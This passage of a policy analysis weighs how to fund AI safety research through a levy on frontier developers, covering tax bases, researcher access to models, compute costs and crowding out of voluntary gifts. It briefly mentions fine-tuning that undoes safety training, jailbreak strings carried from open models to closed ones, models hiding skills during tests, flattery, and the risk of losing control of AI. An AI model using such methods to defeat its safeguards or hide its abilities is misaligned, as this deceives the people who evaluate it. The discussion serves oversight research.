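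These are good reasons not to calculate bills from model scale. They matter less if scale is used only as a threshold, because the leading developers will probably remain far above 10²⁶ operations for as long as they keep training bigger models. The main risk is that the law would miss a smaller company with an unusually capable model. A levy could do without that company's small contribution, but missing the company might be a more serious problem for a safety regulator.

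### The economists' case against taxing compute

Economists have a more basic objection to charging for compute. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) argues that governments should generally tax what people consume, not the equipment and materials businesses use to produce it. The argument relies on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that taxes on production inputs can make an economy produce less than it could with the same resources.

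Suppose a hospital can have a set of scans checked with $100 of compute or $105 of staff time. It would normally choose the compute. A 10% tax on compute raises the compute price to $110, so the hospital uses its staff instead. The job then costs society $5 more, and the government collects no tax on it.

Korinek and Lockwood also treat compute as a form of capital, like factories or machinery. Taxing it discourages companies from building more, which can reduce future output. They therefore think compute taxes would mainly be useful in the distant future, in an economy where AI systems use most resources for themselves and taxes on human spending no longer raise enough money. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* draws on their work to argue against using a compute tax to pay for a universal basic income.

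The argument is strong against a large tax but much weaker against a small levy. With a rate of 0.25%, the hospital's compute would cost $100.25 and it would carry on using it. Economists often estimate the waste from a tax with a simple formula:

waste ≈ ½ × e × t² × S

Here S is the amount spent on the taxed item, t is the tax rate, and e is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If the three developers spend $40 billion a year on compute and e is 1, a rate of 0.25% raises about $100 million and wastes $125,000. A 10% tax would waste about $200 million, which is 1,600 times as much, because the rate is 40 times higher and the formula squares it.

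If training a powerful model endangers the public, a tax on compute could be one way to discourage it. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing activities that harm other people can make an economy more efficient, but they deliberately leave the dangers of AI, including existential risk, out of their analysis.

Faivre and Cen offer some support for charging early in the process. They argue that taxes on customers suit harms that grow with use, such as electricity demand. When the harm comes from producing something and may be irreversible, it makes more sense to tax production directly. Training a dangerous model fits that description better than selling access to it.

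The tax is hard to set because nobody knows the risk with anything like the precision needed. Suppose the three developers' training creates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $16 trillion. The expected damage is $1.6 billion a year, so a tax that raised $100 million a year would be far too low. If the chance is one in a million, the expected damage is $16 million a year and the same tax is far too high. It would be right only if the chance were one in 160,000.

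The price would also be the same for every operation, whether the developer was training a model to predict protein structures or to break into computers. Faivre and Cen suggest lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety tests. That would target risk more closely, but developers might learn to pass the tests without making their models much safer.

A government that wants to discourage dangerous training should probably use safety rules or a separate tax based on the risk. The amount of money that researchers can use well has no particular connection to the damage AI might cause, so a single charge meant to both fund research and discourage dangerous training would probably do at least one of them badly.

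### Other proposals for the same bases

Safety research would have to compete with other uses for this money. The token tax bill, for example, would spend its revenue on needs such as housing and child care. Ramzanali's list also includes taxes on AI revenue, cloud computing, chips, and the electricity and water that data centres use. Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use.

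Senator Sanders's bill would take a share of the companies instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed an American Equity Fund to distribute some of the gains from owning AI companies.

These larger plans could displace a small research levy. A 3% tax on the three developers' revenue would raise $1.5 billion, 15 times as much as the levy, and legislators might feel that the industry had already paid enough. The larger tax could also give companies a strong reason to hide AI revenue, which would reduce the levy's base too. At 3%, A would save $900 million by classifying $30 billion of its sales as something other than AI revenue.

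But a broader tax could also be the easiest way to fund research. Reserving only a fifteenth of that $1.5 billion would provide $100 million without a second set of forms and audits. New AI taxes may be popular enough to pass. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. The law would have to guarantee the research share, because safety researchers would be competing with people who wanted better housing or cheaper child care, and lawmakers could find it hard to defend spending on a disaster that had not happened.

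### Combining the measures

A separate levy could use training compute to determine which companies it covered and AI revenue to determine most of what they owed. The compute threshold would start at 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise or lower it. The law would count sales through partners at the price the customer paid, and large corporate groups would have to report their AI business separately.

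The levy would need a minimum charge for developers with little or no revenue, which could be 0.02% of their development spending, excluding security and evaluation. Suppose a fourth developer, D, spends $5 billion a year developing a model it does not sell. D would owe $1 million, and the other three would split the remaining $99 million in proportion to revenue. A would pay $79.2 million, B $17.8 million and C just under $2 million. The minimum would apply to C only if it spent more than about $10 billion a year on development.

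The minimum would raise little money and bring back some of the problems of measuring development spending, but the sums at stake would be much smaller. If D understated its spending by a fifth, it would save only $200,000, and the other three would have to make up the difference. Excluding D would be simpler, but a company that spent billions on a model it kept secret would then contribute nothing to research on the risks.

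## Can money alone buy the safety research that is wanted?

A levy can pay researchers and rent computers, but some of the most useful safety research also needs access to the developers' own models. Developers have both good and bad reasons to refuse that access.

A grain researcher can rent a field from any willing farmer, but only Anthropic can let a researcher inspect the inside of Claude, its main model. The company could refuse a fund's offer of $100 million for a copy, an amount it takes in about every 11 hours at its November run rate.

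### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for giving outsiders deeper access. It distinguishes black-box access, which lets people send a model questions and read its answers, from white-box access to the model's internal workings, with grey-box access in between. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built, tested and used the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the options in more detail. The table draws on both papers.

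| Access | What a researcher can do | A study it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | Send prompts and read the answers | Trying to talk the model out of its safety rules |
| Sampling details | See how likely the model was to choose each word | Estimating how often it would give a rare, dangerous answer |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Checking whether a dangerous skill comes back after safety training |
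| Internals | Read and change the numbers inside the model as it works | Looking for signs that the model represents something as false while asserting it |
| Training history | Inspect data, code, records and the company's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data that caused it |
| Unreleased models | Do any of the above before launch, or on versions saved during training | Finding a dangerous ability before the public can use it |

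Access to the probability a model assigns to each token can save researchers a great deal of work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts. A researcher who could only ask questions would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With the token probabilities, the researcher could multiply them along that answer and calculate how often the model gives it from a single pass. This works only for wording that the researcher has already thought of.

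Researchers can fine-tune a model to find out what it could do if misused. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of that training. A researcher who can only ask the model questions sees it refuse and may conclude that it can't do what was asked.

Access to a model's internals can provide evidence that no amount of questioning would. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A tester could try thousands of conversations, find no flattery and still have missed the one that triggers it. If the model's internal state contained no trace of whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that it could not adapt its answers in this way.

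The training history helps researchers decide what to test. If they know which tests the company has already run, they can concentrate on the gaps. Access before release matters because the version that customers use has filters and limits on the number of questions, which can hide what the underlying model can do. A developer can give testers a version without the filters or the training to refuse requests, but it is unlikely to offer that version to the public.

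A fund would need deep access to AI systems for some grants but not for others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion paper on AI auditing, defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, because asking a system questions shows how it behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than handing over its internals. This argument is persuasive for a trial of whether a chatbot helps beginners with laboratory work, because the beginners would also only be asking it questions.

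### What researchers can do without permission

A lot of safety research can use open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Beyond Release* (2025) gives interpretability as an example of research that often needs a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With an open-weight model, a university team can read those numbers, alter them and retrain the model as often as it likes. The team can develop interpretability tools, measure how easily fine-tuning removes safety training, or test ways of using one model to monitor another.

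Some results from research on open models also apply to private ones. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks on an open model. Researchers used its internals to find strings of text that defeated its safety training, and the same strings worked on the private models.

Other questions are about a particular company's product. Researchers cannot use an open-weight model to find out whether OpenAI's filters work or whether Anthropic's latest model hides a skill during tests. Open-weight models may also lack the newest abilities. Many come from Chinese companies, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months. A team studying behaviour that appears only in the most capable models might have to wait that long. The delay would do little harm to basic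 research on methods but could be serious if millions of people were already using the private model.

A levy paid only in cash could therefore fund useful research, starting with open-weight models, but developers would still decide which researchers could study the most urgent questions.

### How much access do outsiders have now?

According to Casper and colleagues, publicly known voluntary outside audits were mostly limited to questions and answers as of January 2024. Access has since improved, but unevenly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) found that it still depended on each developer's discretion and that access to internals, training data and source code was "highly limited". They name a few organisations that have had more, including the US government's CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research. The AI Futures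 Project describes METR's access at Anthropic as similar to an employee's.

Even these organisations may have little time. In 2025 AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they will meet their legal duties, suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. A few days may be enough to find obvious weaknesses using existing tests, but it is rarely enough to design a new test, find that it doesn't work and fix it.

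AISI shows that a capable organisation can get access to frontier models and test them without legal powers. It tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

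In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, warned that AISI still relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. It called for a regulator that could compel developers to provide their models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The warning looked justified by September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. AISI had already missed another Anthropic model that month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026).

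The US government reversed its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That is longer than AISI had for all its work on Sonnet 4.5. More money would not have helped, because AISI already had the staff and the tests. A university team with a levy grant would have had even less influence over the companies or the White House.

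### Why cash may not secure compute

Compute is easier to buy than access, but the price varies enormously with the experiment. A rough calculation, using assumed prices of $10 per million tokens and $2 per hour for each advanced chip, gives some idea of the range:

| Experiment | Amount of computing | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a model 300,000 questions | 300 million tokens | $3,000 |
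| Study the internals of an open-weight model | 64 chips for 30 days | $92,000 |
| Train a model at 1% of frontier scale | 10²⁴ operations | $1.4 million |
| Train a model at frontier scale | 10²⁶ operations | $144 million |

The last row uses the earlier estimate of 50,000 chips for about two months. One such run would cost more than a year's income for a fund that raises $100 million annually. The fund could afford experiments at 1% of that scale, but a careful comparison of two training methods might need three runs of each, which would cost $8.6 million in total. None of these figures includes salaries or failed attempts.

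Paying the market price doesn't guarantee that chips will be available. Developers sign contracts for computing years in advance, so a researcher with a one-year grant may find that the largest companies have already reserved the chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. The fund could reserve its own chips. At $2 an hour each, 2,000 chips for a year would cost about $35 million, a third of the budget. The reservation would give researchers a steady supply, but the fund would pay for idle chips if projects started late.

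Reserving computing power doesn't help if the study needs access to a private model's internals. The developer will want to keep the weights on its own servers, so the research has to run there too. The researcher then needs computing power that the developer could use to serve paying customers or train its next model. Even a company's own safety staff can lose out to those uses, as happened at OpenAI.

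### What happened to OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It formed a team called Superalignment to lead the work, but disbanded it less than a year later, after both leaders resigned.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI disputes that it broke its promise. It said in 2024 that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still upholding it.

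The wording left room for this disagreement. One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get 20% each year or 5% a year for four years, as Quartz also reported. Using 2023 as the baseline mattered too. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and its supply doubled every year. By the fourth year it would have 800. A yearly allocation of 20 units would then be 2.5% of its compute, and 5 units would be about 0.6%, yet OpenAI would have kept its promise in full.

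A law that required developers to provide compute would have to be much more precise than one that required money. It would need to state the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the dates, and whether researchers could keep their scheduled time when a product launch ran late. Someone outside the company would have to check the records.

### Paying the levy in compute

If the law were that precise, an in-kind contribution could be worth more to researchers than cash. The developer already has the chips, and its engineers know how to run large experiments. If some chips would otherwise be idle overnight, the developer could supply $20 million worth of computing at little cost.

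A developer that pays the levy in computing or model access can easily inflate the payment. Suppose it owes $20 million and pays with access to its models at list prices. If every $10 of use costs the company $4 to provide, its real contribution is $8 million. It could also offer old chips, or new ones at times when nobody else wants them. To limit this, the law could value the contribution at the lowest price that any large customer pays, and the fund could refuse computing that its researchers didn't need.

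Computing also ties researchers to the company that provides it. They can spend cash with another supplier, but they cannot move a study of Claude's internals off Anthropic's servers. The company might be able to see which experiments they were running and prepare a response before they published. The fund also cannot hold computing in reserve. If its largest payer contributed only chip-hours and then went bankrupt, the experiments using those hours would stop at once.

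The fund should therefore decide how much of the levy to take in cash and how much in computing. It might take $80 million in cash and ask developers for $20 million in computing for approved projects. If developers made that choice, they would probably offer whatever was cheapest for them at the time.

### Minimum shares for safety research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has made a much larger proposal. Its 2026 plan followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support efforts to control the pace of AI development. One option in the plan would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

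Companies could do the safety research themselves or donate the compute to outside non-profits. Donating would be close to a research levy paid in compute instead of money, although the companies would choose the recipients. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% and raising it once the rules work. It also recommends trials at 5–20%.

Even the lowest figure is far larger than a typical levy. For OpenAI, 5% of planned compute spending would be more than $9 billion a year. That is over 90 times the income of a fund that receives $100 million a year, and several times what all the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Outside researchers could not use that much for years, so most of it would stay with the developers' own teams.

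A company required to spend money on safety research would have a strong reason to describe ordinary work as safety research. The description would often be partly true. Training from human feedback made models safer and easier to sell. A tool that explains why a model makes mistakes could help researchers catch deception, or help engineers build a better model. Inspectors can count the chips a project uses, but they know far less than the company about what the project is for.

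The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish, by default, the results and code from everything they run on the safety allocation. A company that used the allocation to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. Auditors with access to the full records could let companies withhold sensitive details, such as code that revealed a model's design, but not advances in capability.

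This cleverly avoids arguments over definitions, but the group acknowledges that a company may keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing anything about them. The research would then be open but less relevant. As an alternative, the group suggests that auditors check whether each project is really about safety and estimate how much the company gains from it.

A levy fund would have less trouble defining safety research, because its own staff would choose the projects. They might still accidentally fund work that made models more capable, but no developer could fill the programme with its own product research. Publication would be a sensible condition of the fund's grants too.

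### Who would give up the compute?

Chips used for safety research cannot do anything else at the same time. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled which other uses a developer should take them from. In the model, one company starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

The model covers a period of very fast progress, which starts when AI can do all of a software engineer's work and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company's compute doubles every six months, and better AI also speeds up the research.

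The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of the risk builds up with each month that a powerful model is in use, and part comes from each increase in capability, however long it takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later risk. The speed of learning depends on s, the percentage of compute used for safety:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5)

The speed of learning is 1 when the share, s, is 5%. Doubling the share to 10% makes learning only about a fifth faster, because half of the learning comes from sources that need no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

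Extra compute for safety can come from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which slows progress. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to existing models for longer. Halving capability research's share of compute would extend the 18 months to about 22.

Slower progress also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will no longer need once the period ends. If customers can use all of that compute, their share will jump from 45% to 95%, so delay would hurt them more than giving up compute now. If they can't use any of it, delay would hurt them much less, and capability research should give up compute as well. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the period ends.

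Gan then lets customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. If the shares stay constant throughout, this raises the safety share from 5% to about 14.8%, while the customers' share falls to 35.2%. Doing more of the safety research early works better, because knowledge gained in the first months reduces the risk in all the later months. With that timing, the modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. In a version that starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

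These two results are closer than they look, because the extra safety research roughly halves the total risk built up over the period in both cases. The model calculates the chance of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H), where H is that total risk. H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in one case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the other.

These percentages depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the same group's judgement about how much a slower approach would help. If safety research is less productive than that, the extra compute will achieve less. The 63.5% threshold also depends on the assumptions used. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers. With that split, Gan finds it cheaper to take compute from capability research,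 even if customers could use all the compute this freed.

More importantly for a levy, the model keeps all the compute inside the company. It has no outside researchers, so it can't show whether an independent fund would use the chips better. It assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its chips and enforce the shares. A small levy would also hardly affect how the company divides compute between customers and research. If OpenAI supplied $100 million of computing a year, that would be about 0.05% of its planned spending, too little for its customers or researchers to notice.

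### Attaching access to a levy

Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan for a voluntary assessment fund, companies would pay assessors and would have to give them enough access to do the work. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference. The EU's code of practice has no such fund, but its signatories similarly agree to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means.

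A levy law could set the terms of researchers' access to models one grant at a time. Suppose the fund awards a team $800,000 to find out whether fine-tuning restores a model's knowledge of biological weapons. The grant would specify the model, permission to fine-tune it, 12 weeks of use and a number of chip-hours. The developer would have 30 days to provide this access or object. A small panel with technical staff would hear objections, much as Casper and colleagues suggest for disputes over auditors' requests.

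As a starting point for deciding how much access to ask for, Charnock and colleagues suggest basing it on how far the model's capabilities have advanced. For a minor update, testers would be able to question the model and get basic information about it. For a large leap in capability, they would get full access to its internals. These levels are meant for tests of dangerous abilities, but a levy fund would support other research too, so it would also have to consider what each study needed. An interpretability project, for example, might need the internals of a fairly harmless model.

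The penalty for refusing researchers access would have to be far larger than the FRONTIER Act's $10,000 a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue might willingly pay that to keep out researchers who could embarrass it. A daily fine of 0.01% of annual revenue would cost the same company $5 million.

If lawmakers rewarded access with a lower levy instead of requiring it, companies could pay to avoid giving it. A company that owed $40 million a year, with a quarter off for opening its models to outside researchers, could keep them closed by giving up the $10 million discount. The companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to pay. A discount could still encourage developers to do more than the law required, such as lending engineers to help outside teams.

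It also matters which country passes the law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists ten gaps in the UK's rules, including the lack of legal powers over model access, and notes that most of the leading developers are outside the UK's jurisdiction. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposes compulsory testing because companies might then withhold their technology from Britain, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

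The United States has more power over its own companies, but its fund might not be able to share access with researchers abroad. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. An American levy law would need to exempt approved researchers from such licensing rules. Otherwise, a German team could win a grant and then wait months for a licence.

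### Could access leak secrets or help attackers?

Developers have reasons to be careful about giving outside researchers access to their models. A thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without any safeguards. More limited access can also reveal secrets, and Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's design from the probabilities it gave for each word. A version without safety training could help a dishonest researcher plan a cyberattack. A researcher who worked with several developers might unintentionally pass ideas from one to another.

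Most studies don't require a copy of the model, so a developer can keep the weights on its servers and let researchers send in experiments, including some that use the model's internals. Casper and colleagues also describe a system in which researchers write their experiments on a mock version and the company runs the finished code on the real model. For the most sensitive work, researchers could go to a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities.

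Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, match each kind of access to the risks it creates and to safeguards such as temporary accounts and records of every action. Their approach would suit a levy fund, because a team that only needed word probabilities would not have to meet the security standards for handling model weights. The fund could pay for background checks and secure equipment, which would help small universities qualify.

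Remote access to a model's internals still needs work. A company that withholds the weights may still release enough intermediate results for someone to reconstruct them. Encrypted methods can be slow on large models. Until remote access improves, the deepest studies may have to take place on site, which limits the number of teams and takes up the developer's staff time. The law could count a reasonable part of that time towards the company's levy.

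Casper and colleagues point out that developers constantly recruit from each other, so an employee who changes jobs may be a greater risk to trade secrets than an outside auditor bound by a contract. The comparison is less reassuring for a large programme. Fifty teams of four would add 200 people with some kind of access, and one careless person could be enough to leak a secret. It would be safer to give deep access to a few experienced teams at first, while many others worked with questions or open-weight models.

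Confidentiality can also protect a company from embarrassment. If researchers had to sign an agreement that let the developer approve their paper, the developer could remove an awkward finding by calling it a security risk. The fund should write the agreement instead. The agreement might give the developer 90 days to fix a dangerous flaw and let the developer ask the fund to remove technical details, but the fund would decide what to publish.

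## Would a levy replace what developers already give voluntarily?

Frontier developers already give outside safety researchers some money, computing power and model access. They might stop if a levy made them pay for the same work, an effect economists call crowding out. These gifts are small, so outside researchers would probably gain much more from a levy than they lost. Cuts to developers' own safety teams are a bigger worry, because those teams cost far more and outsiders would struggle to detect the cuts.

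### How a levy could leave the total unchanged

The theory starts with donors who care only about the total spent on a cause. In *The private provision of a public good is independent of the distribution of income* (1983), the economist Peter Warr showed that moving money from one such donor to another does not change the total, as long as both keep giving. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986) that if a government taxes these donors and spends the money on the same cause, they give a dollar less for each dollar of tax, until they give nothing.

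Suppose a developer would voluntarily contribute $20 million without a levy. A levy doesn't change how much money it keeps for any given total contribution, so it still wants to contribute $20 million in total. A $15 million levy would therefore reduce its voluntary giving from $20 million to $5 million. Only a levy above $20 million would make it contribute more than it wanted to.

James Andreoni argued in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) that donors may also enjoy giving itself, which he called a "warm glow". For a company, the equivalent might be good publicity, friendlier regulators or early contact with researchers it would like to hire. Paying a levy brings few of these benefits, so a developer would have a reason to continue some of its gifts.

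The table shows what this means for three developers that each give $20 million a year. In the middle column, each dollar of levy reduces gifts by 50 cents.

| Levy on each developer | Total if gifts fall by $1 per $1 of levy | Total if they fall by 50 cents | Total if they don't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| $15 million | $60 million | $82.5 million | $105 million |
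| $50 million | $150 million | $150 million | $210 million |

The developers can't withdraw more than the $60 million they were giving, so the larger levy would raise at least $90 million of new money. The smaller levy might raise no new money, but it would still change who chose the research, because an independent fund would control $45 million of the $60 million.

### How much do gifts fall in practice?

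Andreoni tested the theory in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993). Each person in a group of three divided seven tokens between themselves and a shared account that benefited the whole group. In another version, two of each person's tokens went into the account automatically. If the players had cared only about the total, they would have put in two fewer tokens of their own. They put in about 1.4 fewer, so the compulsory contribution displaced voluntary giving equal to 71.5% of its value.

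How far a levy replaces voluntary giving depends on whether people notice who is paying. In *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis* (2005), Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston split $20 between each participant and a charity, and participants could then give more. Some started with $18 for themselves and $2 for the charity, and others with $15 and $5. The larger starting donation hardly reduced gifts when the experimenters didn't explain where it came from. But when they described it as a tax on the participant's own money, gifts fell by almost as much as the starting donation rose. A developer would notice a levy, which is a reason to expect heavy crowding out, although companies may not respond as students did.

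Charities also do less fundraising when they receive government grants. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011), Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that grants reduced private donations by about 75% of the grant, almost entirely because of this drop in fundraising. Safety researchers with a levy grant might similarly stop asking developers for money, and those who study these developers might welcome that.

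Evidence on research budgets is more mixed. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 33 sets of results in *Is public R&D a complement or substitute for private R&D?* (2000), and about a third suggested that public money replaced private spending. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, a later study of defence research in rich countries, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found instead that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by roughly 5%. But most of this evidence is about governments giving companies money, not taking it from them as a levy would.

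### What happened when Britain replaced donations with a levy

Britain switched gambling companies to a levy in April 2025. Previously, the regulator required them to contribute each year to organisations working on gambling harm but did not fix the amount. They now owe a percentage of the previous year's gross gambling yield, which is roughly what customers lose. *Statutory gambling levy*, the government's guidance, sets the rate at 1.1% for most online operators, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, and 0.1% or 0.2% for most others.

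The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. GambleAware, the charity that received most of the old donations, had been getting roughly £50 million a year. Even if all of those donations stopped, the field gained about £70 million. This is weak evidence of how companies would behave given a free choice, because the levy replaced the duty to donate and the government expected the donations to end.

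Research receives 20% of the money, prevention 30% and treatment 50%. The research share for 2025–26 is £22.1 million, according to the University of Glasgow's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. That money has paid for a new research centre, 19 partnerships, 32 rapid evidence reviews and four policy fellows.

The charities that relied on donations did less well. GambleAware had commissioned research and treatment for more than two decades, according to SBC News' *GambleAware leaves with head held high as charity celebrates legacy* (2026), and had campaigned for a compulsory system. But the government gave the commissioning work to public bodies. Most of the charity's industry funding went to the levy instead, according to Vixio's *GambleAware’s Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* (2025), and its trustees planned to close it by 31 March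 2026. The founder of another charity told SBC News (2026) that the closures could drive experienced people out of the field.

Companies had to pay by October 2025, but charities in England could not draw on the new prevention grants until April 2026, according to Murray's ministerial statement (2025). The government offered three months of transition grants from that April to charities affected by the switch between the two systems, as reported in SBC News' *Government clears the air for gambling charities with transition grants* (2026). GamCare, the largest treatment charity, kept a £16 million reserve to protect its services.

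An AI levy could create the same gap if developers ended their gifts when the law passed and the new fund needed a year to hire staff and choose projects. The fund could avoid most of the damage by paying for existing grants until they expired. If developers had been giving outside groups $30 million a year, continuing those grants would use less than a third of a $100 million annual budget.

Britain made the change partly to secure independence, after critics objected that GambleAware depended directly on industry money. But when the public research funder, UKRI, invited bids for its new £10 million centre, it required applicants to find partners outside universities and included the industry in its list of possible partners. Researchers complained fiercely, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*. UKRI has since described the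 centre as free from industry involvement, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre*.

### What developers give to outside researchers now

The leading developers' joint effort is the AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023 with just over $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave only part of that, because several philanthropists also contributed. The fund has made two rounds of grants, and the 11 recipients of the second shared more than $5 million in December 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan for a voluntary assessment fund, a single company would pay at least as much every year as the AI Safety Fund has raised in total.

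Developers also support the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by Britain's AISI. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, while Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic provided computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In February 2026 another £12 million, from backers including OpenAI and Microsoft, brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI's share was $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would pay for more of the projects experts had already approved and would not affect the selection.

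The programme received more than 800 applications and funded 60. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute promised another round in the summer of 2026, but it later said on *The Alignment Project*'s website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. A researcher who had spent the spring preparing an application would have had to look for funding elsewhere.

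Companies run smaller schemes of their own. Anthropic offered $5 million in 2026 for independent tests of AI's effects on users' wellbeing, along with model access and technical help. Most awards will be between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and the company has agreed not to veto or delay findings, according to ICTworks. In November OpenAI promised $2 million for research on children's safety. Both companies also have fellowships, which support useful work but also let a company try out possible employees. Waters (2026) reported in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* that OpenAI's first fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides a stipend and access to models.

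| Gift | Amount pledged | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (October 2023) | Just over $10 million, including philanthropists' money | Two rounds of grants, with more than $5 million in the second |
| OpenAI to the Alignment Project (February 2026) | $7.5 million | Project has awarded over £27 million from all its backers |
| Anthropic's wellbeing grants (2026) | $5 million | Applications closed in September |
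| OpenAI for research on children's safety (November 2026) | $2 million | Newly pledged |

These pledges total about $25 million over just over three years, and $14.5 million of that was pledged in 2026. The list leaves out fellowships, donated computing and gifts of unknown size, such as Microsoft's to the Alignment Project. Even if including them doubled the 2026 figure to $29 million, a $100 million levy would still add at least $71 million.

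The OpenAI Foundation could soon give much more than the companies. The non-profit, which controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million that year, almost all of it to community groups. It has since approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the foundation's tax filing.

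Little of that billion is likely to go to safety research. The foundation also pays for medical research, work on jobs and community programmes. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* mentions more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers biological threats, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models. If a quarter of that went to model safety, it would be about $32 million, more than all the companies' known pledges for 2026. The company would pay the levy, not the foundation, but the foundation's board might still decide that safety research no longer needed its help. If it withdrew that $32 million and the companies withdrew their $29 million, a $100 million levy would add only $39 million.

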